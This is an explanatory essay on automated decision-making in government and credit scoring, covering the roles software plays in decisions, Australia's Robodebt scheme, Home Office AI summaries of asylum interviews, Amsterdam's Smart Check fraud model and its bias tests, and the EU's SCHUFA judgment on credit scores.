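# Automated decision-making: from fact-finding to final decisions, and the safeguards proposed for it

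## What is an automated decision, and which parts of it can a machine take?

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system for part or all of the process that leads to a decision about a person. Welfare and tax agencies use it to calculate payments and pick cases for investigation, airports use it to check passengers' identities, and banks use it to score people who apply for credit. Australian social security law has allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001. Hofmann and Pflücke found in *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024) that systems in European public administration very rarely cover every phase of a procedure. More often the software supplies a figure or proposes an answer, and an official does the rest.

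The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, describes five roles for an automated system in its guide for those agencies, *Automated Decision Making* (2025). The system can find facts, give a summary or preliminary assessment, support the decision-maker with law and policy, recommend an outcome, or make the decision.

### One claim, five roles

Denise, a fictional tenant, applies to a fictional rent supplement scheme after her employer cuts her shifts. The scheme pays half of any rent above 30 per cent of a tenant's income, up to $150 a fortnight. Tenants must claim within 28 days of the drop in income, but an officer may accept a late claim in special circumstances. Denise claims on day 49 because she has been in hospital.

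**Finding facts.** The system matches Denise's details against payroll records at the tax office and finds an income of $840 a fortnight. It takes her rent, $500, from the online form. Under the guide, both steps are automated fact-finding, which covers data from other sources and data the person enters. At this point the machine has only produced a few entries in a file. Someone still has to judge whether the payroll record belongs to this Denise and whether $840 is her normal fortnightly income.

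**Preliminary assessment.** Thirty per cent of $840 is $252. Denise's rent exceeds that by $248, and half the excess is $124. The system puts this amount on the file with a note that she meets the income test and is 21 days late. An output like this, which is produced before the decision and may inform it, is an interim assessment. Risk scores and case summaries are other examples. The officer can use or ignore the assessment. Denise might see a version of it as an online estimate before any officer opens the file.

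**Supporting the decision-maker.** The officer turns to the lateness. The machine shows the section of the law on special circumstances, the agency's policy on illness and two tribunal rulings, and the officer must type in reasons before closing the file. The machine supplies material but no answer, so the officer does all the weighing, though what the officer weighs will depend partly on what the screen shows.

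**Recommending.** The system now proposes an outcome, here accepting the late claim and paying $124, which a person is supposed to accept or reject. A human formally makes the decision, but the amount of work they do varies a great deal. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper on reforming Australian federal law, describes both ends of the range. At one end, the officer analyses the computer's work independently before signing. At the other, the officer agrees and signs with little or no analysis.

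**Deciding.** The system could also make the final decision, the step that settles the claim and takes effect for Denise. It would grant or refuse the claim, send her the notice and start any payment without anyone looking at the file first. People still write the rules beforehand and may reconsider the result if she objects. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also wants any law that authorises such a system to name a position with ultimate responsibility for its decisions, such as the secretary of the department.

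If Denise had claimed on day 20, the decision would have required only arithmetic. A claim on day 49 involves discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes by judging the individual case. The Ombudsman advises Australian agencies to avoid automating discretion until they have taken independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise it personally.

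A real claim doesn't have to pass through all five roles, and one piece of software can fill several of them. But later roles depend on the results of earlier ones. If the $840 is wrong, so is the $124, and so is any recommendation to pay it. An officer who checks only the recommendation may see no sign of an error made two steps earlier.

### Two other ways to divide the work

Engineers had split up shared work between people and machines long before this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. This makes it possible to describe Denise's claim accurately, since software does nearly all of the fact-finding and an officer does all of the thinking about the hospital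 stay. The claim has no obvious place on an older, much-cited scale, which put ten levels of automation in a single line.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. An officer who used to ring employers to ask about wages, and now reads a figure off a screen, has to notice when the figure looks odd. That may be harder for someone who no longer hears from employers.

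The last stage, carrying out the action, is not listed separately among the Ombudsman's roles. In benefits work, it means sending the letter and releasing the money. Agencies can automate this stage without automating the decision. For example, an officer may decide a claim, and a computer then makes the payments every fortnight.

In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, the legal scholar Palmiotto (2024) draws on a survey of systems that European states use in migration and asylum, and groups them into four categories by what their output is for. In automated triage, software sorts and routes cases. Britain's settlement scheme for EU residents, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, used it to send the more complex files to more senior officers. Automated suspicion flags people for further investigation, such as couples whose planned marriage the Home Office's software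 rates as a possible sham. In automated evidence, the output helps to prove a fact. The German asylum office, for example, uses software that assesses a recording of an applicant's speech and adds probabilities to the applicant's file, such as 60 per cent Levantine Arabic and 20 per cent Gulf Arabic. The fourth category is the solely automated decision, which data protection law defines as one taken without meaningful human involvement. In visa, residence and citizenship cases, Palmiotto found solely automated decisions only where the outcome favoured the applicant.

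| Role of the system | Stage of the task | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Acquiring information | Evidence |
| Summary or preliminary assessment | Analysing information | Triage, suspicion or evidence |
| Support with law and policy | Analysing information | No close match |
| Recommendation | Selecting an action | No close match, unless the human check is empty |
| Decision | Selecting an action, often carrying it out too | Solely automated decision |

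The schemes differ most in the second row. In the Ombudsman's terms, a risk score is a preliminary assessment regardless of what happens next. Palmiotto would class the same score as triage if it sends the file to a senior officer, suspicion if it prompts a visit from investigators, and evidence if an officer later cites it in a refusal. A score can fall into more than one of these categories. The British marriage tool mainly triggered investigations, but its rating also stayed available to caseworkers who dealt with a later application for permanent residence. For the person concerned, how the score is used matters more than its technical description, since being investigated and having evidence on file against you call for different protections.

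Palmiotto's scheme is weaker on recommendations. Oriol Mir, in a chapter of the volume by Hofmann and Pflücke, offers a helpful distinction between systems that provide an input, set a default or take the decision. A default is an outcome that the official can correct. The word suits many real recommendations because it draws attention to what happens when the official does nothing.

### Rules, learned patterns and language models

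None of these roles requires any particular technology. A rules-based system applies conditions that people have written, in the form "if this, then that". The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment open to anyone over 18. The program reads the applicant's age from an identity document and approves the payment if the applicant is old enough. The formula for Denise's $124 would take a few lines of code. According to the Department, most automated decision-making in Australia's federal government uses relatively simple systems like these, though discussions of artificial intelligence in government can easily obscure this.

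In machine learning, programmers supply past cases and the software works out patterns from them. The Department's example is a payment for a "charitable purpose", which is hard to define as a neat list of conditions. A program could study earlier applications and the decisions on them, and infer whether a new application qualifies. An agency could do the same with Denise's late claim by training a system on ten years of such claims. The system would predict what officers used to decide, which is close to deciding whether her circumstances are special but not the same, and it would reproduce any bias in the old decisions.

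The kind of system also affects how well anyone can explain the result. Mir observes in Hofmann and Pflücke that reasons are easier to give when software applies written rules, since well-designed rules are the legal conditions themselves written as code. With deep learning, a type of machine learning that passes data through many successive layers of calculation, even the programmers often cannot explain why the system reached a given result. Mir concludes that the simpler system will often be preferable. Rules can be coded badly, however. The Attorney-General's Department lists typing errors, faulty logic and oversimplified readings of the law among the errors that get into code, and when a rule misstates the law, the error affects everyone the rule is applied to.

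Language models are machine-learning systems, trained on very large amounts of text, that generate text in response to instructions. The Department's examples from 2024 go no further than a pre-filled decision letter, which the computer generates from data a person has entered and which a person then reviews and signs. Given Denise's form, the hospital's letter and the relevant law, a current language model can draft the whole decision, including findings of fact, an argument about special circumstances and reasons for the outcome.

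This makes the five roles harder to tell apart. The draft combines fact-finding, a summary, legal support and a recommendation in fluent prose, and an officer has to separate them to check it. The written reasons also may not match whatever led the model to its answer. A model can produce a plausible argument for refusing Denise about as readily as one for paying her.

To judge how much power a system has, it is better to start with its role than its technology, because the two vary independently. A three-line formula can cut off someone's income with no human involved, while an elaborate model may only assign files to officers.

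### Where the law draws its line

Legal systems attach rights to decisions, above all the right to have a court review them, so they need a way to distinguish a decision from the work that precedes it. Australia's test goes back to the High Court's *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v. Bond and Others* (1990). The Tribunal, which licensed television and radio stations, had held an inquiry into the businessman Alan Bond. It made five findings of fact about his conduct and concluded from them that he would not be found a fit and proper person to hold a licence, and that the companies he controlled were no longer fit to hold theirs. Bond and the companies went to court over eighteen separate decisions, findings and rulings. The statute on judicial review covered "decisions" without defining the word, so the judges had to work out which steps in the Tribunal's reasoning a court could review.

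According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, a decision is something "final or operative and determinative" on the matter under consideration, meaning that it settles the matter or has effect as a ruling on it. A conclusion an official reaches along the way does not generally count, unless the relevant statute specifically provides for it and it resolves an issue of substance. In Denise's case, the $840 and the 21 days are steps towards the decision, which is the refusal or grant.

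The list of eighteen challenges suggests why such a line is useful. If every finding were open to separate review, people could litigate a case piece by piece before it was decided, and many of those disputes would not affect the result. A person can still challenge a faulty step by challenging the final decision that rests on it. But the judges were dealing with the reasoning of human officials. An automated step can come close to determining the outcome, and the Department accepts that some steps may therefore need the same safeguards as a final decision. This leaves open which steps the law should treat that way.

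Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of Denise's supplement would meet both conditions. European regulators read "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement. They also treat the right as a general prohibition, so an organisation has to comply whether or not anybody objects. The article covers both public bodies and companies, whether their software uses simple rules or machine learning.

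There are three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the organisation and the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision is based on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must include suitable measures to protect the person's rights. Mir notes in Hofmann and Pflücke that human oversight is one possible measure. The organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest before it can use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, in a solely automated decision. This limit would apply to Denise's hospital letter.

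Article 22 does not apply if an officer gives real thought to the recommendation on Denise's claim, even though software found the facts and proposed the answer. Palmiotto objects that most systems in use therefore fall outside its specific safeguards, since they assist officials rather than replace them. Other parts of the GDPR still govern the use of Denise's data. Britain kept the EU rule after Brexit but has since loosened it. A 2025 statute lets organisations make solely automated decisions in more cases, provided they have safeguards. Whether that is wiser than a general restriction is disputed.

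### How common these systems are, and what they are meant to achieve

Estimates of how common automated decisions are depend heavily on what counts as one. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), collected the available figures in a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, though the share was 10 per cent among large firms. The ICO counts a decision as automated only if no human is meaningfully involved, and it suspects that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making.

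The figures for finance look quite different. In 2024, 75 per cent of British financial firms said they used AI, and 55 per cent of those uses involved automated decision-making. Only 2 per cent of the automated uses were fully autonomous. The two sets of figures rest on different definitions, because most of the financial systems would hardly qualify under the ICO's strict one. The wider definition gives a better idea of how often software influences the outcome.

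Central government has a public register of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. By November 2025 it listed more than 100 systems, including risk scoring for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and tools that select tax cases for investigation. Australia has no close equivalent, but the Attorney-General's Department found 46 federal statutes with provisions that authorise automated decision-making. Neither count shows how many people received a decision that no human had looked at, and a single tool can process millions of claims. The business surveys are also two years old, and language models have improved a great deal since, so current use is likely to be higher.

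The case for automation starts from the weaknesses of human administration. Australia's Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on administrative law, described them in 2004, and the Attorney-General's Department considers the description still relevant. Legislation is complicated and often ambiguous. Parliament amends it frequently, and different versions can apply to different people at the same time. Staff leave, training is limited, and those who stay work under pressure. Officials will make mistakes under these conditions, and a program that always applies the correct version of the rules could prevent some of them.

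Speed is the simplest of the claimed gains. A system can approve a simple application almost instantly, and it can handle a sudden rise in claims when an agency could not train staff in time. For Denise, that could mean rent money this week instead of next month. The Department also expects greater consistency, with similar cases treated identically and less room for an official's prejudices or irrelevant facts. This gain depends on the quality of the rules. An officer who misunderstands the rent formula will get some claims wrong, but the same misunderstanding in the code affects every claimant until somebody finds it. The ICO similarly says that the features that make automation attractive also increase the harm from errors and biases.

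Much of this describes what well-designed systems could do, and measured results are scarcer. The largest figure in the ICO's assessment comes from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which estimates that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. This is a forecast by the department that runs the systems, and it covers only money, so it does not show how many of the people the algorithms flag were entitled to what they claimed.

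## What happens when a machine finds the facts or chooses whom to investigate?

Denise's rent supplement depended on her income in a single fortnight, and the payroll match gave the system a figure for that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme, later known as Robodebt, that estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their income for the whole year. The department used these estimates to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits.

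### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian benefits fall as earnings rise, and by law they depend on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings as they went along, while employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. Robodebt's software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the software recorded a possible overpayment.

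Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She correctly reports zero earnings for each fortnight on benefits. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
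| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Error | A$1,000 too low | A$1,000 too high |

The two errors cancel out over the year, but she received benefits only in the second half, so only the second error affects her supposed debt. In a simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$550 with no income, but would lose A$450 of it with an income of A$1,000. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of A$5,850 that she does not owe.

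The tax record in this example is accurate. The mistake is to use her earnings for the whole year to determine how much she earned in March.

Deanna Amato's case was very close to this. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit for the second, but the system averaged her wages over all twelve months. Her test case in 2019 led the government to admit that such debts were unlawful. Peter Whiteford, who analysed departmental data for the royal commission on Robodebt, discusses her evidence in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* and shows that averaging could have suited few people. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year. More than 80 per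 cent of people whose income varied had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

Officials had reason to know this before the scheme began. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services' lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The royal commission found that officials then left averaging out of the proposal they sent to Cabinet and falsely told ministers that the way income was assessed would not change. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the federal judge who later approved compensation, noted that the government also carried on despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging as a basis for a debt.

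### Who had to prove what

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. In the older process, a mismatch was a reason to review a file and did not always lead to a debt. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. They checked the papers, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details.

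Robodebt dropped most of that work. According to the royal commission's account, which Self-Employed Australia has reposted, recipients now got a gross income figure and a period that might not match the time they had worked. Unless they supplied details that contradicted this information, the system automatically raised a debt, potentially with a 10 per cent penalty. The estimate was what Mir calls a default, except that the recipient, not an official, had to correct it.

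Disproving a debt was often hard. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a short overview of the inquiry, explains that the scheme covered overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a casual job five years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people having to track down old payslips and bank statements. The department had legal powers to get the same information from employers. A person who didn't reply had not necessarily accepted the figure, since the letter could have gone to an old address or the person could have been ill.

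According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each, by taking money out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

A class action began in November 2019, and a first settlement in 2021 provided about A$112 million. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants sought to reopen the case, alleging that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* said this would be the largest class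 action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it, which it did on 23 June 2026. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on the allegation about the officials. Legal and administrative costs could bring the new package to A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

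Some of the people who got letters had been overpaid. The settlement pays nothing to people whose debts were based on income details they supplied themselves. So the data match found some real discrepancies, as it had before 2015, and the unlawful part was treating average income as proof of a debt.

An officer with a calculator could have made the same error, and the department had sometimes used averaging before. Automation increased the volume and reduced the number of people who looked at each file. The old process reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt produced unlawful debts against about 100,000 people a year on average, usually without anyone phoning an employer first.

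### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Fact-finding software can now work from written text as well as figures. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain, uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. A second tool searches official notes on conditions in the applicant's home country and summarises what it finds.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of both tools. The summary tool had two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used it and 15 worked without it, and in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those who had summaries finished a transcript 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. In a separate trial of the search tool,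 50 users saved an average of 37 minutes per case compared with 30 colleagues who worked without it.

The Home Office acknowledges that these trials are small. It chose the offices because they were available, and staff reported their own data. The savings are large enough that they probably aren't due only to these limitations, though the exact figures deserve little weight.

The evidence on quality is weaker. In the pilot, specialists read every summary before decision-makers received it and removed 9 per cent for inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office later checked a sample of decisions and found a similar proportion sound whether or not staff had used the tool. But the staff who used it never saw the summaries that specialists had removed, and summaries are no longer checked in this way before staff receive them.

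The search tool went to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. The Open Rights Group used parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests to find out what had happened since (*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*). Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent failed the initial assessment. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed, which is 15 per cent of the whole sample.

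The campaigners compare these figures with the 9 per cent from the pilot, but the tests may not be the same. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office's description of the newer test, in which a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting one's bearings in the case or if it scores 2 or lower for factual consistency. A summary with no false statements could therefore fail for being unhelpful. The specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The failure rate could therefore overstate how many summaries contain false statements and understate how many omit important facts.

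The campaigners' other well-known figure, that specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries, is an estimate. The Home Office has not published how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate is based on 203 checked summaries and the roughly 70,000 cases the ministry handles in four months. The true share could be higher, but it would still be small unless the tool produced far fewer summaries than that. Both tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model might well do better.

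### Can anyone notice what a summary leaves out?

Suppose an applicant says on page 31 of her transcript that police visited her brother after she fled. If the summary gives the wrong year for the visit, the date may conflict with her written statement, and a careful reader might notice the error. If the summary omits the visit, the rest of her account still makes sense, so the decision-maker may not notice that anything is missing and may conclude that the police lost interest in her after she left.

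Some omissions are easy to notice. If a summary described an escape but gave no reason for it, most readers would go back to the transcript. But when the missing facts would strengthen an account that already seems complete, a person who sees only the summary generally can't tell that they are missing, however experienced or conscientious the person is.

The Home Office relies on its decision-makers to check the summary against the transcript. Norris (2026), the minister at the time, told Parliament in *Asylum* that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes had been spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the problem, because people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and some pilot users described the summary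 as a refresher. But the pilot did not measure how much of each transcript users read, so its results don't show whether they read faster or skipped pages.

The pilot summaries were harder to check than they had to be because they didn't show where in the transcript each fact appeared. The designers had left these references out to keep the tool simple. Some users said they saved little time because the references were missing.

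The applicant is the person most likely to spot a missing fact. She can correct the record of her interview, but she doesn't see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell applicants that it has used AI on their claims. Showing her the summary would be an easy way to check it, at least where she has a lawyer or interpreter to help.

The borders inspectorate may look into the Home Office's asylum tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), it has asked the campaigners for more information while it plans next year's inspections. The Home Office says the tools only assist trained caseworkers and do not make decisions.

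### Why most flags are wrong

Agencies that can't investigate every claim have to choose some, and many now use a risk score to choose. The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles to help it spot childcare benefit fraud, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, some of them into poverty, and the whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Officials' actions as well as the algorithm's output contributed to the 35,000 wrongful accusations, so the figure is not an error rate for the algorithm.

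When wrong claims are rare, even a model that sounds accurate will mostly flag people whose claims are correct. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 claims are wrong, and the model catches 80 per cent of those but mistakenly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag 160 wrong claims and 980 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
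| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags, or 14 per cent, are right. The other 980 people get an investigation they did nothing to deserve. Wrong flags outnumber right ones because 10 per cent of 9,800 people is far more than 80 per cent of 200. A "wrong claim" can also be an honest mistake, so the 160 may not all be cheats.

The developer could truthfully say that this model classifies 90 per cent of claims correctly, but that figure is close to useless here because a program that never flagged anybody would get 98 per cent right. For the people concerned, the important figure is the share of flags that are right, which depends heavily on how common wrong claims are. If half of the 10,000 claims were wrong, the same model would flag 4,000 of them correctly and 500 people by mistake, so 89 per cent of its flags would be right. With only the original 2 per cent of claims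 wrong, it would have to cut its mistaken flags from 10 per cent of correct claims to about 1.6 per cent to get even half of its flags right.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal in 2019, when it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Caseworkers were already referring suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted software that would flag fewer people for investigation and be right more often.

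Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy". It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

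They then tested it for bias anyway, since other information can stand in for nationality. The journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* obtained the code and had the city run further tests on its data. They compared four ways of measuring fairness, with these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
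|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, where flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Both results can be true because the city's investigators had judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications to merit investigation.

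A smaller example shows why a developer can't simply fix all of these at once. Two groups each have 1,000 people, with 100 wrong claims in the first and 200 in the second. A model catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims in each group (80 and 160), and half of its flags in each group are mistaken, so it also wrongly flags 80 people in the first group and 160 in the second. That is about 9 per cent of the people with correct claims in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. The flags are equally reliable for both groups, but someone with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second. Equalising those rates would make the flags less reliable for one group than the other, or make the model miss a larger share of one group's wrong claims.

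Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but it is a political judgement that testing could not have settled.

The first version failed the test because applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite for applications that had not merited it. This weakened the link in the data between a migration background and meriting investigation, and the gap in wrong flags almost disappeared. Internal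 tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and so did the difference between parents and other applicants.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias had returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged, with women 22 per cent more likely than men.

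Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but in their normal work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The threshold was too low for a population in which problems were much rarer, and raising it would have helped. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. Some of it may have been chance, because there were so few applications in each group.

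The project manager wanted another year to work on the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible city official, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had told the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the plan was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

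Rotterdam abandoned its own fraud model after journalists exposed its bias. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that examining the model's categories would have revealed the problem before anyone used it. Checking the categories is worthwhile, but Amsterdam removed the most obvious ones at the start and still got a biased model. The city learned more from running the model on new applications and looking at who got flagged.

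### "A flag is not a decision"

Supporters of these systems point out that a flag by itself takes nothing away from anyone. In Amsterdam an employee examined each flagged application, and most of the harm in the childcare scandal came from what officials did to families after selection. An agency with limited staff also needs some way to choose whom to investigate. If it investigated 1,140 of the 10,000 claims above at random, it would still bother about 1,117 people whose claims were correct, and it would find about 23 wrong claims. The model finds 160, about seven times as many.

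Human selection can also be biased. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to a process it knew was biased, and nobody had systematically tried to correct that bias. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks in the Pulitzer Center's article why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

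This is a good argument against comparing a model with perfection. It doesn't justify Smart Check, which flagged more people than ordinary caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. A city that wanted to continue could reasonably have asked for more time, but it had no evidence yet that applicants would be better off.

Random selection also gives every honest applicant the same chance of being investigated, regardless of nationality or sex, which the count of errors doesn't measure. It also lets the agency estimate how common errors are, whereas a model trained on past investigations has data only on people somebody already suspected. An agency could use a model for most of its checks and select the rest at random, so that it could at least check whether the model was still working.

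Whether a flag decides anything depends on what the agency does next. It was fair to say that flags decided nothing in Australian data matching before 2015, when an officer looked into each mismatch and might well drop it. Under Robodebt, the same kind of mismatch became a debt if the person did not disprove it. Even with a proper investigation, a flag can affect the applicant, who may wait longer for money and have to hand over bank statements. An investigator who knows that the computer picked the file may also be inclined to find something wrong. An agency that says its flags decide nothing should be able to say how many flagged people it cleared and how long that took.

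Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city instead use the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model would also make plenty of mistakes, but people flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than be investigated.

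## When does a score or recommendation count as the decision?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. Much as welfare agencies defend their flags, SCHUFA argued that only the lenders make a decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, and held that producing a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

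### The credit agency and the bank

A lender turned down a woman, named in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms that it compares a person with a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse would not order it to say more. OQ sued the authority, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to the score.

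The CJEU found that the score met each of the article's conditions. The GDPR does not define a decision, but its preamble says that one "may include a measure", and the judges thought this broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the score rested solely on automated processing. The judges also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They concluded that the score significantly affected OQ, even though another company sent the refusal.

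The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. A bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee look at each application, and the agency's score would not count as a decision even though it settled the outcome. OQ could not then demand the information people are entitled to about Article 22 decisions. SCHUFA would not have to give it to her, and the bank could not, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency arrives at a score. The court called this a gap in legal protection and read "decision" broadly to close it.

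The consequences for credit agencies could be large. The CJEU confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a score that lenders draw on strongly is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. Germany's statute on credit scoring regulates the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could authorise their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

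### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment contains no percentage. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved, so a different finding could lead to a different answer.

Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores. The first refuses 97 of them. The second asks for payslips and bank statements, and refuses 60. SCHUFA calculated all 200 scores in the same way, but it has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants and may not have made one about the second's. It may not know how each bank uses the scores. To be safe, an agency would have to find out, or treat every score as a decision.

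Even 97 refusals don't prove that the first bank relied on the score. Its staff might also have read the payslips and found that nearly all these applicants couldn't afford the loan. A better test is whether the bank also refused low scorers whose other documents were good. If it did, it was relying on the score.

The broad reading can also be criticised for leaving the word "solely" with little effect. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and courts normally assume that every word in a statute has a purpose. Yet if any influential score counts as a decision, it makes no difference that a person decides afterwards. Davis and Schwemer (2023) acknowledged this difficulty in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, a few months before the judgment, but they favoured a reading broad enough to include recommendations. They thought it absurd that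 an organisation could escape the rule by adding a person whose involvement made no difference. The word "strongly" partly answers the objection, since a lender who really weighs the score against other evidence treats it as one input among several.

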